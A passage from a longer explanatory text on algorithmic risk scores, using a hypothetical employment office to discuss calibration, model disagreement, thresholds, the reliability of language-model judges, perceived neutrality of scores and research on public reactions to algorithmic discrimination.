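or roughly 17% to 43%. The office's threshold of 35% lies inside that range, so its records don't settle whether these people belong in the low band or the middle one. It would need about 320 past cases before the upper end of the interval came down to 35%. More cases would pin down the rate for the group, but even with a million the office would still not know which 60 people were going to find work.

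Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a score is useful. If half of all jobseekers find work, a model that gives everybody a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help an office decide whom to train. A score can be calibrated for one outcome and not for another, so anyone who calls a score calibrated has to name the outcome. The hospital algorithm's scores, for example, were well calibrated for cost but badly calibrated for health.

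### One person, many groups

A score of 33% is a rate among people who resemble the jobseeker, and people can resemble her in many ways. Suppose that 28% of people over 50 found work within six months, as did 45% of people with a bookkeeping certificate. She is 52 and has the certificate, so she belongs to both groups, and both rates are correct. Choosing which group to use is known as the reference-class problem. The office might look for closer matches, such as women over 50 with the certificate who had stopped work to nurse a parent. But it may find only three, two of whom got jobs, and a 67% rate based on three people is hardly a better guide.

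Lundberg and colleagues put the same difficulty into mathematical form. They call people observationally identical if they have the same values on every recorded feature. The best possible prediction for any of them is the average outcome of the group, and the expected squared error of an actual prediction has two parts:

expected squared error = variation within groups + squared error in estimating the groups' averages

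The first part is called irreducible error because no better method can lower it while the features stay the same. Adding features lowers it by making the groups narrower, but narrower groups contain fewer cases, which tends to increase the second part, learning error. The survey had 12,942 features. Even if each had only two values, there would be 2^12,942 possible groups, far more than the people who have ever lived.

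Models can score a combination of traits that is missing from their data by making assumptions. Logistic regression, for instance, can estimate one weight for age and another for the certificate and add them, even if its data included no 52-year-old bookkeepers. This often works, but the resulting percentage looks the same whether the data included thousands of similar people or none.

### Equally accurate models

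The analyst's two models put the jobseeker in different bands although they were equally accurate overall. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call this predictive multiplicity and work out how much such models can disagree. Suppose two models each predict a yes-or-no outcome correctly for 800 of 1,000 people. They disagree wherever exactly one of them is wrong, so the number of disagreements can range from zero, if both are wrong about the same 200 people, to 400, if their mistakes don't overlap.

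The share of people for whom the best model and a competitor give different predictions is at most twice the best model's error rate plus whatever extra error the analyst will tolerate. Models can therefore disagree more when outcomes are harder to predict. Real models often disagree less than this limit allows, because they make many of the same mistakes. Marx and colleagues also examined data on American defendants that the news organisation ProPublica had published in its investigation of the COMPAS reoffending score. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave the opposite prediction for more than 17% of people, and 44% got a different prediction from at least one competing model.

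Two models can agree on every yes-or-no prediction and still give the same case very different scores. In a constructed example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), two models make identical yes-or-no predictions for all 400 cases, but one gives a particular case a risk of 9.3% and the other 40.0%. In the employment office, those scores would fall into different bands.

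Accuracy tests often can't settle which model to use. Suppose 33% really is the rate among people like the jobseeker. A model that gives them all 33% has an average squared error of 0.33 × 0.67, or about 0.221. A model that gives them all 38% has an error of about 0.224, because being five points too high adds 0.05². The second model is only about 1% worse on this measure, which an analyst could easily miss, but it moves them all into the middle band.

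### Setting a threshold and showing a band

The office then sets its cutoff at 35%. Of 100 people who score 34%, about 66 won't find work, and of 100 who score 36%, about 64 won't. These groups are almost alike, but the office offers the long course only to the first group.

The threshold also implies a view about what training is worth. Assume, for simplicity, that the €3,000 course does nothing for people who would have found work anyway and brings an equal benefit to everyone else. Among people with a score of p, a share of 1 − p can benefit, so the course pays for itself if (1 − p) × benefit is more than €3,000. A threshold of 35% implies a benefit of about €4,600 per person helped, and 30% implies about €4,300. The head of the office may only have asked how many places she could afford, but she has in effect chosen one of these values, and nobody can tell which from the word "low" on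 a screen.

The band finally removes the distance from the line, so that a 5% chance and a 34% chance look the same to the caseworker.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports on a competition, the Fragile Families Challenge, that tested whether richer data and better methods would shrink these problems. The competition used the survey that Hennessey took part in. The organisers gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between a child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship and eviction, and the main carer's layoff from work and participation in job training. The teams could see the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers judged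 the predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld.

Entries were scored by R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect prediction. The best entries reached about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. For layoffs, the winning model's squared error was only about 5% lower than if it had predicted the average for every carer. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the winners and better than many of the entries. Three of its variables described the mother at the birth, and the fourth was an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

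These R² values are hard to compare because the yes-or-no outcomes differ in frequency. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes*, 21% of carers in the training data had been laid off, but only 6% of families had been evicted. Plain accuracy would be even more misleading, since a prediction that no family would be evicted would be right about 94% of the time.

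The teams' predictions were much closer to one another than to the truth. This is consistent with the finding that equally accurate models can conflict, though it seems to contradict it. When little is predictable, good models predict something near the average for most people, so their predictions differ only slightly. A slight difference is still enough to change the decision for anyone near a threshold. Marx and colleagues also searched for the model that conflicted most with the best one, whereas the teams were trying to win.

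Lundberg and colleagues later explained part of the failure by interviewing 40 of the families, many of them chosen because their children had done much better or worse than predicted. Some causes came too late for the data, such as the unexpected death of one girl's father after she turned nine. Others were trivial. A boy called Charles, who attended an online school, spent one term working in the basement, where he played video games. The survey happened to ask about that term, and he reported a grade average of 1.75, when the model had predicted 3.15.

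The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict, so Cantrell and colleagues tried 484 from the same survey, training up to 15,160 models for each. Most were still not very predictable. Even for the most predictable ones, this elaborate procedure usually did little better than a very simple one. They have so far used only half the sample and plan to repeat the analysis on the other half.

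The survey may also have been too small. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar competition in the Netherlands, which used a survey and government records on about six million people. The task was to predict who would have a child within three years. The best model for the government records identified 64% of the people who had a child, but only 55% of the people it predicted would have one did. A fine-tuned language model did no better than established methods based on decision trees. Beyond about 100,000 cases, more data barely improved the predictions.

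Of the people the best survey model predicted would have a child, 91% did, but the model missed a third of those who had one. Much of its accuracy came from one question, which asked whether and when people intended to have children. A model that used only the answer to that question beat most of the competition's entries. Sivak and colleagues also simulated the chance involved in conception, pregnancy and contraceptive failure. They measured its effect using F1, a score that combines both kinds of error and equals 1 for perfect predictions. Chance alone limited the highest possible F1 for the survey to between 0.86 and 0.94. The best survey model scored 0.76, so this kind of chance explains only part of the shortfall.

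The employment office has an easier task in one respect, because it predicts only six months ahead, rather than three or six years. Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions when the interval is very short, or when past outcomes are a good guide to later ones, as they may be for employment. That is a reason to measure the accuracy of the office's own model. Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to check whether the achievable accuracy is good enough for the purpose, and whether a complex model predicts more accurately than a simple one or an expert.

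### Ratings from language models

When a language model does the rating, some of the uncertainty comes from the scoring. Researchers have measured this mostly in models that grade texts, called judges, and the simplest test is to have a judge grade the same text several times. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, two small models graded each response three times. One repeated its score exactly in 97.3% of cases and the other in 92.3%. These scores were much steadier than those in the experiments where at least one rating in five differed from the model's most frequent one. But the steadier model agreed less well with human ratings. Its correlation with them was 0.59 for factual knowledge and only 0.03 for mathematics, so anyone who checked only for consistency would have trusted the wrong model.

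Switching to a different model can change a result more than running the same model again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a model acting as a judge agreed with itself 86% of the time at a setting that allows considerable randomness, while different judges agreed with one another 76% of the time. An organisation that uses only one model will never notice the disagreement between models.

The wording of an instruction can also change a judge's answer. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two instructions that asked for the same thing in different words. It also measured how often each judge agreed with itself when the instruction was identical, to separate the effect of wording from random variation. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them by more than the threshold the study had set for practical importance. Judgements were least stable on the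 task with an ordered scale, which is the task most like scoring. Within one family of models, larger models were not reliably more stable.

A third test swaps the order of two answers. A consistent judge should still prefer the same answer, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) proposes counting how often a judge doesn't. It also proposes measuring circular preferences, where a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, by the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to give a proper ranking. Averaging many runs removes random variation, but as *The Coin Flip Judge?* points out, it doesn't remove a preference for whichever answer comes first.

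An employer who asks a language model to grade applications from 0 to 100 also makes choices such as which model to use, how to word the instruction and perhaps how to order the applications. Unlike an applicant who sees only a grade of 71, the employer could easily check how much these choices change the grades, for example by running the same applications again with a reworded instruction.

### Caseworkers simplify too

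People also leave things out. A caseworker who meets a jobseeker for fifteen minutes forgets most of what she hears and gives extra weight to whatever struck her. She may judge the same person differently on a Friday afternoon, and she usually leaves no record of how she weighed the facts.

Psychologists have long compared statistical prediction with clinical prediction, in which a professional combines the information in their head. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* sums up at least seventy years of this work: in many fields, simple statistical models predict complex outcomes as accurately as people do. The examples include recidivism, psychiatric disorders and success in a PhD. "As accurately" is a modest claim, but it is enough to make a cheap and consistent formula attractive. Lundberg and colleagues cite a stronger result about bail by Kleinberg and others,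 who estimated that replacing judges with a model could reduce pretrial detention by 40% without more crime and with smaller racial disparities. (Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so an estimate like this needs assumptions about them.)

This evidence shows that a score can leave out a great deal and still be no worse than a person's judgement. Much of the extra information a person considers may be irrelevant, or the person may use it badly.

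The omitted information may still be useful. In the Dutch competition, people's own plans were more informative than most of the register data. News that an old employer will rehire someone is the same kind of information, but the office's form has no box for it. A caseworker can ask about it, and the office could add the question to its form.

Comparisons between people and models also depend on the outcome someone chose to measure. If researchers had judged the hospital's doctors on how well they picked expensive patients, enrolling a very sick patient with low costs would have counted as an error. A model can beat professionals at predicting a proxy even when the professionals are better at achieving what the organisation wanted. The case for the model is strong when the proxy is close to that goal.

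Scores do have the advantage that their errors are easier to trace than a caseworker's. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the hospital algorithm's bias, and help to reduce it, because they had its inputs, its outputs and patients' later health.

### When the omissions matter

Suppose the employment office also predicts who will miss next week's appointment, and texts everyone with a risk above 20%. The prediction leaves out nearly everything about these people, but hardly anyone has reason to mind. The office is predicting exactly the outcome it cares about, and past attendance is a fair guide to future attendance. Staff learn within days whether the prediction was right, and a mistake results in one unnecessary message or an empty quarter of an hour.

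The same score from the same model becomes dangerous if the office starts using it to cut the benefits of people it rates as high-risk. Whether a simplification is harmless depends as much on how people use it as on how they built it.

Fast feedback can partly make up for an unstable setting. If a bus route closes and people start missing appointments, staff will see it within a week or two and can refit the model. Feedback helps much less when the model predicts a poor proxy. The hospital algorithm's forecasts of cost kept coming true, so anyone who checked them against actual costs would have become more confident in a score that underestimated how ill Black patients were.

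The score for the long course meets few of these conditions. The local labour market can change in a month, while the office waits six months for each result. A forecast of whether someone will find work is also a poor measure of how much training would help them. Anyone the office wrongly leaves out may lose months of wages. To learn who gains from the course, the office could give some places by lottery to people who score between 30% and 40%, and compare how the winners and losers get on.

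## Why scores are taken to be neutral

The head of the employment office could know everything the score leaves out and still have good reasons to call it objective. Suppose a local newspaper reports that a caseworker gave a training place to his neighbour's son. If caseworkers choose by judgement, she can only say that she trusts her staff. If they follow the score bands, she can show the reporter the young man's score and a rule the office wrote before he applied. She can give this answer however accurately the score predicts employment.

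### Rules as an answer to distrust

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to fixed calculation when outsiders distrust their judgement. An official who faces hostile reporters, courts or politicians needs an answer that doesn't depend on her character. A calculation can provide one, because anyone who applies the same rule to the same data will get the same result.

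American credit scoring fits this argument fairly well, because it spread after Congress had banned discrimination by race and sex in lending. But computers had also made scoring practical by then, so it is unclear from the history how much of the spread was due to distrust.

A fixed calculation offers what the historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison call mechanical objectivity, the ideal of following a set procedure that leaves no room for personal judgement. Such a procedure prevents a caseworker's friendships from affecting the result, but a poor proxy or outdated records can still distort it. People can easily overlook these other sources of error because they usually suspect officials of being partial or careless. Once a rule has dealt with that suspicion, they may not think of anything else to object to.

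An organisation may also adopt a procedure because others consider it proper, whether or not it improves the work. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued this about organisations in general in 1977, and it plausibly applies to employment services. Nearly all of the European services surveyed in 2025 profile young jobseekers, so a service can defend profiling by pointing to the others and may have to explain a decision not to profile.

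Companies that provide algorithms can appeal to the same wish for legitimacy. The communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie calls this the promise of algorithmic objectivity. Busuioc (2020) writes in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* that the promise of efficient, cheap or "neutral" solutions has led public bodies to adopt algorithmic systems. She worries that these systems will repeat past discrimination and make it harder to notice by giving it "a seeming veneer of neutrality and mathematical objectivity".

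### Making unlike people comparable

Before the office had scores, a caseworker might have described one client as an experienced nurse who had lost her confidence, and another as a young welder without a certificate. Nobody had to say which of them had better prospects. Once the nurse has a score of 33% and the welder 41%, the welder ranks higher, even if nobody set out to compare them. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens study how numbers make unlike things comparable. *What's Observed in a Rating?* (Esposito and Stark, 2019) cites them for the stronger claim that a number forces people to compare.

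The Michelin guide originally covered matters such as ingredients, originality, atmosphere and view separately, and nobody can sensibly add these up. From the 1930s it gave restaurants a single rating of one, two or three stars. A British ranking of prisons similarly combines escapes, education, management of resources and the time staff take to answer the telephone. Preventing escapes can conflict with educating prisoners, and somebody had to decide how much each should count, but the ranking doesn't show that decision.

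Esposito and Stark add that people tend to assume a number means the same to everyone. They compare this with money, since a price is the same whether the buyer won the money by gambling or got it from her grandparents. A caseworker can likewise pass a score to a finance department without explaining the jobseeker's circumstances, which makes the score look independent of anyone's point of view.

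But people soon add their own interpretations. *Experiences of Digitized Valuation* (Lee, Mennicken and colleagues, 2024) discusses research by Justesen and Plesner on a public debt-collection organisation whose algorithm classified citizens by their readiness to pay. Staff added categories of their own, such as "difficult" and "angry" people. The organisation had not meant the original categories as a ranking, but its staff turned them into one. In the same way, a caseworker who sees the word "low" on a screen could easily turn a forecast about a jobseeker into an opinion of her.

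Lee, Mennicken and colleagues also point out that people often don't know a system is measuring them. Even if they do, they may not see how it turned their behaviour into a score, so they find it hard to challenge the result. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a score is neutral.

### A number that everyone can see

Ratings keep spreading although people complain about them. Esposito and Stark collect complaints from critics in fields as different as wine, finance and higher education, who say that ratings oversimplify, are opaque to outsiders, forecast badly and aren't objective. Los Angeles, for example, fell from 10th to 17th place in a ranking of cities within a year, although a city hardly changes that fast. But 47 universities appeared in every US News and World Report top 50 from 1999 to 2006, and some critics see such stability as a sign of bias.

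Esposito and Stark agree with these complaints but think they overlook what ratings are for. For example, parents who want a school that employers will respect need to know what employers think of each school, and employers in turn take account of what others think. Esposito and Stark call this second-order observation, in which people observe how others see a thing rather than the thing itself. The parents can't find out what all those employers think, but they can look at a ranking and be fairly sure that the employers have looked at it too.

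Such a ranking can guide people who don't believe it. Bordeaux wine merchants who disagree with the critic Robert Parker still need his scores to set prices or plan next year's purchases, because their customers and competitors know the scores too. Esposito and Stark argue that this is enough for people to treat a rating as a fact. They are also less troubled than most critics by failed forecasts. Ratings influence what people do, so they help bring about the future they are supposed to predict. Esposito had already asked, in *Economic Circularities and Second-Order Observation* (2013), whether anyone can observe the economy from outside.

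The argument was written for public ratings and fits some scores better than others. Once Freddie Mac had put a FICO score of 660 into its standards, lenders who wanted to sell it mortgages had reason to check borrowers' scores, whether or not they thought the scores were accurate. The argument fits a jobseeker's score less well because employers and other jobseekers never see it. The score could still be a shared reference point inside the office, where a caseworker who takes over a colleague's client knows that the colleague saw the same band.

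Esposito and Stark explain why ratings succeed, but say they aren't assessing whether ratings lead to better decisions. Their account therefore gives an organisation no reason to think that a popular score is a good one. If people value a rating mainly because others look at it, they should abandon it when others stop looking, however accurate it is, and researchers could check whether they do.

### Belief, blame and a common reference point

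An organisation may use a score because its managers believe it is accurate, because it protects them from blame, or because they need a shared reference point. They may also want to save money, but that doesn't require the score to be neutral. Asking managers about their motives would be of little use, because they would probably name accuracy, the most respectable one, whatever their actual motive. How they behave when circumstances change is better evidence. The table shows the behaviour we would expect if managers had only one of these motives.

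| Main motive | A more accurate but unfamiliar score becomes available | Outsiders can no longer check decisions | Partner organisations switch to another score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in accuracy | Test it and switch | Keep using the score | Switch only if the other score predicts better |
| Protection from blame | Wait until courts or regulators accept it | Rely on the score less | Switch if keeping the old score would be hard to defend |
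| Shared reference point | Keep the score that everyone knows | Keep using the score | Switch with them |

A ministry could run an experiment to test why offices use scores. It could offer a more accurate score to a random half of its employment offices and, separately, tell a random half that following the score will count in their favour if a jobseeker complains. If this promise greatly increases use of the score and better accuracy makes little difference, the main motive is probably to avoid blame. The ministry could also vary whether neighbouring offices get the same score, to study the need for a shared reference point.

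An organisation often has several motives for using a score, and these may vary from person to person. The analyst may care about accuracy, while the head of the office worries about press coverage and the finance department wants a figure that all branches report in the same way. Each can support the score without agreeing with the others about why it is useful.

Whether a score protects anyone depends on how far outsiders pursue their questions. Busuioc uses a common definition of accountability, in which people have to explain their conduct to others who can question them, judge them and impose consequences. Someone who explains a decision by saying "She was in the low band" can still be asked why she was. Busuioc argues that when an official uses a score to help make a decision, a proper account must cover both how the algorithm reached its result and what part the result played in the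 decision. She leaves responsibility with the people who provide, buy and use the system.

### Reactions to discrimination by an algorithm

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, the psychologists Bigman, Wilson and colleagues tested whether the public blames an organisation less when an algorithm did the harm. Participants read about AeonTech, an invented software company that hired almost no women. An audit had found that the company's initial screening caused this by giving women's applications fewer stars than men's. Some participants, chosen at random, read that an algorithm did the screening, and the rest read that a human personnel specialist did. The researchers based the story on a recruiting tool that Amazon had developed and then scrapped.

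The table shows average answers from three of their experiments. The first four rows use scales from 0 to 100, and the last uses a scale from 1 to 7.

| Participants' rating of | People analysed | Algorithm | Human | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectivity | 230 | 51 | 25 | 1.04 |
| Prejudiced motivation | 230 | 54 | 72 | 0.69 |
| Discrimination | 230 | 80 | 89 | 0.41 |
| Own outrage | 770 | 61 | 73 | 0.42 |
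| Own outrage (Norwegian technology workers) | 155 | 6.2 | 6.6 | 0.34 |

The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. If the answers follow a bell curve and we pair people at random, one from each group, the person who read about the algorithm would give the higher rating for objectivity in about 77% of pairs (d = 1.04). The person who read about the human would be more outraged in about 62% of pairs (d = 0.42). With no difference between the groups, both figures would be 50%.

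An average rating of 51 out of 100 doesn't show a strong belief in the algorithm's objectivity. The gap between the algorithm and the human is so large mainly because participants rated the human so low. Bigman and colleagues measured objectivity by asking whether the screener was data-driven, relied on facts and was unaffected by personal opinions. These questions come close to measuring mechanical objectivity but reveal little about accuracy or impartiality between groups. Participants also rated the algorithm 80 out of 100 for discrimination, so they could think it fairly impersonal and still see that it treated women worse.

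The result for outrage needs some caution. The difference was not statistically significant in a first sample of 240 people, and the researchers then registered a plan to enlarge the sample to up to about 800 people. Enlarging a sample after a non-significant result makes a false positive more likely. However, people were also less outraged at the algorithm in five further experiments, which covered race and age as well as gender, with effect sizes between 0.26 and 0.80. The smallest effect came from by far the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population. The difference is therefore probably real but modest.

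Bigman and colleagues argue that people are less angry when an algorithm, rather than a person, marks women down because they think an algorithm is less likely to dislike women. In the experiment with 770 people, this belief accounted statistically for the whole difference in outrage. The researchers measured the belief in that experiment but didn't vary it, so the analysis can't prove that the belief caused the difference.

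The gap doesn't seem to come from ignorance of the technology. Among the Norwegian technology workers, it was wider for those who said they knew more about AI than the average Norwegian, and there was no clear gap for those who rated their knowledge lowest. But the workers rated their own knowledge, so the ratings may partly measure confidence.

Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found in *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?* that people are less likely to see bias in a gender or racial disparity when an algorithm produces it than when a person does. This was also true of members of the groups who suffer such discrimination. Bonezzi and Ostinelli explain this differently from Bigman and colleagues, saying that people expect an algorithm to treat everyone equally because they believe it applies its rules without regard to individual characteristics.

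Bonezzi and Ostinelli also found that this belief makes people less willing to act against possible discrimination and more inclined to accept stereotypes. This would make sense if people reason that a fair test has found a real difference between the groups. In one experiment, however, Bigman and colleagues found no sign of the effect on stereotypes. Agreement that men are statistically better at mathematics than women averaged about 20 out of 100 whether an algorithm or a human had discriminated. That result comes from a single exploratory question and isn't conclusive, but the effect on stereotypes is less certain than the effect on perceived bias.

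If people do give algorithms the benefit of the doubt, they may do so where scrutiny is most needed. *Assumptions About Algorithms’ Capacity for Discrimination* (Jago and Laurin, 2022) points out that algorithms can make discrimination systematic and also obscure it. Organisations could benefit from using a score, since Bigman and colleagues found that people are less likely to hold a company legally liable if its algorithm discriminated. This doesn't prove that any organisation adopted a score for that reason.

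A company that hands its screening to an algorithm may get less credit for success as well as less blame for failure. In another experiment, about half of the 211 participants, chosen at random, compared two companies with equally good records on hiring women. They rated their praise and similar reactions at 42 out of 100 for the company that owed its record to an algorithm, and 51 for the one that owed it to a human.

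### Objections to being reduced to a percentage

People in other studies were far from reassured. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, invited 19 people to a laboratory in a British city and showed each 15 invented cases in which a computer had refused someone a loan or a promotion, denied them the cheapest car insurance, moved them off an overbooked flight or frozen their bank account. The participants thought aloud as they rated how fair each decision was.

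The title comes from a participant who complained that a decision ignored a man's actual ability and success. Others said that the system left no room for negotiation, or that it judged someone by what other people had done. But one participant thought a decision could be "statistically fair" if the system's inferences were accurate, and found it hard to judge a computer morally when it only does what people tell it to do. Another said that an outcome was deserved by the computer model's standards but might not be in a court of law.

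The participants were more willing to accept a refusal if the person could have acted differently. They tended to approve of decisions based on speeding or unpaid debts and to disapprove of those based on gender or place of birth. This idea of fairness differs from applying the same rule to everybody.

Binns and colleagues then tested four ways of explaining a decision, one of which told the customer about a similar person in the data. In one example, an insurer told a driver called Sarah that it had compared her with Claire, who was about her age, drove about as far and later had an accident. When 65 people saw several explanations of the same decision, they rated this kind as less fair than an explanation of what would have to change for a different result. When 325 people each saw only one kind of explanation, or none, the differences mostly disappeared.

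The explanation about Claire may seem unfair because it makes the statistical reasoning visible. Any score based on past cases judges Sarah by other drivers, but a number alone doesn't show this. If that is the reason, some scores look neutral partly because people don't see where they come from. Binns and colleagues didn't test this directly, and people may also have thought that one comparison with Claire was too little evidence for a decision.

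A more basic limit of their study for this question is that computers made all the decisions, and all of them went against the person. A refusal from a bank manager might have produced just as many complaints.

According to Bigman and colleagues, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) found that people consider algorithmic hiring decisions less fair than human ones. *Ruled by robots* (2024), an article on how people perceive algorithmic decisions, groups this work with an experiment by Lee (2018). In its summary, people think an algorithm doing a "human task" lacks intuition and judgement, and they consider it less fair and trustworthy, or reductionist (reducing people to a few measurable features).

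### Why people reach different verdicts

The belief that makes an algorithm look unbiased can also make it look inhuman. Bonezzi and Ostinelli's participants thought that an algorithm ignores who people are and applies the same rules to everyone. This will reassure someone worried about sexism but insult someone who thinks her employer should notice her achievements. The findings of the two groups of studies can therefore be consistent, because the same belief can lead to different reactions.

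In one of Bigman and colleagues' experiments, the same 458 people showed both reactions. They were first told only that a company, AeonTech, used an algorithm or a human to screen applications, and they rated their outrage at the company. Outrage was higher for the algorithm, at 23.6 points out of 100, than for the human, at 11.4. They were then told that the screening discriminated against women. Outrage rose by about 41 points for the algorithm and 49 for the human, and the final levels, 64.5 and 60.2, did not differ significantly. Participants thought it less acceptable for an algorithm than for a human to screen applications, but they still attributed less prejudice to the algorithm.

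This experiment also shows limits to what an organisation can gain from using a score. Anger rose less when the company used an algorithm, but it wasn't lower overall. Participants also didn't rate the algorithm as fairer or less fair than human screening. Newman, Fast and Harmon had found a difference, but Bigman and colleagues asked about fairness only after revealing the discrimination, and by then participants gave both processes about 20 points out of 100.

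*Ruled by robots* reports that people are willing to leave analytical tasks to an algorithm but reluctant to leave social ones, and that they particularly dislike algorithms making moral decisions. Many organisational decisions involve more than one kind of task. People might let a program estimate a jobseeker's chance of finding work, which is an analytical task, but not let it decide whether she deserves help. An office that groups these estimates into bands and uses the bands to allocate courses is using the estimates for both tasks.

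The evidence here doesn't isolate whether people object more when a mistake does more harm, though it seems natural that they would. Almost all participants in the British laboratory study judged the airline's decisions very unfair, so Binns and colleagues left those decisions out of the later experiments. Yet losing a seat on a flight is often less serious than losing a promotion. Perhaps the airline's decisions seemed worse because the passengers had done nothing to justify being singled out. To measure the effect of stakes, researchers would have to keep the decision the same and change only what the person stands to lose.

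How people judge an algorithm can depend on the outcome they received and the alternative they have in mind. Someone who has just read about a sexist personnel specialist compares the algorithm with him, while someone who has just lost a promotion may compare it with a wise and patient manager. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a study in which people viewed AI more favourably if they had first thought about the limits of human decision-making. A survey could therefore get more positive answers about algorithms by first asking about human bias. The head of the employment office could have the same effect if she began her defence of the bands with the caseworker's neighbour.

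People may also compare the algorithm with an overly flattering idea of human judgement. Bonezzi (2022) proposes that people think they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones, although both are black boxes. A manager who says that a candidate "wasn't the right fit" gives a familiar kind of reason, but the candidate learns no more about how the manager weighed the facts than she would from a score.

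The studies don't all measure the same thing. Utz (2024) cites a review that found most experiments ask about fairness in general, or about procedures and personal treatment, rather than about discrimination between groups. Someone could call a score unfair because nobody listened to her, while believing that it treats men and women alike. Researchers could separate these judgements by asking about prejudice, accuracy, respect and equal treatment in the same experiment. They could also ask people about decisions that affected them, since Bigman's and Binns's participants were judging what happened to strangers.

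### The case for a fixed rule

A fixed rule can prevent real injustices. In a large American experiment that Bigman and colleagues cite, researchers sent employers equivalent CVs under different names, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more responses. A points table that excludes names would remove this opportunity to discriminate. It would also stop a caseworker from favouring his neighbour's son, provided he can't change the son's data. *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?* (Pethig and Kroenung, 2022) notes that women often experience bias in human decisions and may turn to algorithms hoping for a neutral evaluation. That hope may sometimes be mistaken, but it is reasonable if the alternative is an interviewer who has discriminated before.

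A fixed scoring rule also makes it easier to find out what went wrong. To detect discrimination by employers, researchers had to invent applicants and send out CVs. A personnel specialist cannot judge the same person again as if for the first time, but an auditor can change the name on an application and rerun the scoring program, or run thousands of past cases through it and check which groups fall below the threshold.

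This advantage exists only if somebody can check the rule and does. A company that keeps its program secret can claim the neutrality of a rule while preventing anyone from checking it. Busuioc therefore recommends that public bodies prefer interpretable models over secret or technically opaque ones. Public bodies also need someone with the power to question the result and demand a remedy, because publishing a formula doesn't by itself help a jobseeker who lost her course.

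Esposito and Stark are more sceptical about openness, arguing that it often reduces trust because it reveals that the people who made a rating could have chosen differently. An office that publishes its 35% threshold, for example, will have to explain why it isn't 30%. Their prediction is plausible, but it is a weak reason for a public office to keep its threshold secret. If people trust the bands only because they don't know that somebody chose them, their trust rests on a mistake, and those who lose a course can't contest the choice.

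A rule can be unfair even if everyone applies it faithfully. Bigman and colleagues describe three ways this can happen: a programmer may mark women down on purpose, a program may learn to imitate biased human decisions, or its data may reflect past unfairness. For instance, a hiring model might mark women down because women left the company more often, although they left because of sexism at work. Removing names from the data would not fix this. An office that can show it followed its rule therefore still has to defend the rule itself.

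People also disagree about what a neutral rule would be. *Laypeople’s Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) reports two experiments on hiring and bail, in which 1,193 participants disagreed about "affirmative" algorithms, which deliberately favour historically disadvantaged groups. Some people think a neutral rule must ignore group membership, while others think ignoring it leaves past injustice in place. An audit can establish which of these rules an office follows, but not which it should follow.

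Fixed rules aren't the only procedures that people accept as fair, either. Esposito and Stark cite the sociologist Michèle Lamont's research on academic reviewers, who almost always considered their procedures fair and thought that subjective judgement helped them choose the best candidates. In architectural competitions, juries can't settle all the criteria beforehand, because each entry may interpret the task in its own way. (The reviewers were describing their own procedures, and rejected candidates might have been less satisfied.)

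A fixed rule works best where an organisation can say in advance what should count. The employment office can easily say that a caseworker's friendships must not affect who gets a course, but it can't list every fact that should affect the decision, such as news that a jobseeker's old employer is about to rehire them. It could keep the rule for most cases and let caseworkers depart from it if they state a reason, which a colleague who doesn't know the jobseeker could then check.

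## How people weigh algorithmic advice in experiments

A caseworker who is allowed to depart from a score must decide how much weight to give it when it conflicts with her own impression. Suppose she meets a jobseeker and thinks he has a 50% chance of finding work, but his score is 33%. She could ignore the score, adopt it or choose a figure in between. Psychologists have run many experiments on choices like this, and their results seem to conflict. In some, people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's, while in others they reject an algorithm that has just outperformed them.

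### Weight on advice

In the standard design, a participant makes an estimate, sees some advice and then makes a second estimate. Researchers calculate how far she moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a participant's first estimate is 40, the advice is 60 and her final answer is 50, she has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the advice, so she has given it a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. A caseworker who lowers her estimate from 50% to 40% after seeing a score of 33% has moved 10 of the 17 points, which is a weight of about 0.59.

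A high weight is a mistake only if the advice doesn't deserve it. Suppose that the caseworker and her adviser both make errors, that these errors are independent, and that neither of them tends to guess too high or too low. The weight that gives the smallest expected squared error is then

best weight = E₁ / (E₁ + E₂)

where E₁ is the average squared error of her own estimates and E₂ that of the advice. If the adviser is a colleague who is exactly as good as she is, the best weight is 0.5. If the advice is the average of n such colleagues, E₂ is only E₁/n and the best weight is n/(n + 1), which is 0.8 for four colleagues and more than 0.99 for 300. A weight of 0.6 would therefore be too high for one colleague and much too low for 300.

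The best weight also depends on the question. Someone forecasting a patient's costs should have given the hospital algorithm described earlier a lot of weight, but a doctor judging how ill the patient was should have given it less. If the caseworker and the model both rely on the same outdated information about the labour market, they will err in the same direction, and no weighting of their estimates can correct that.

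### A preference for algorithms

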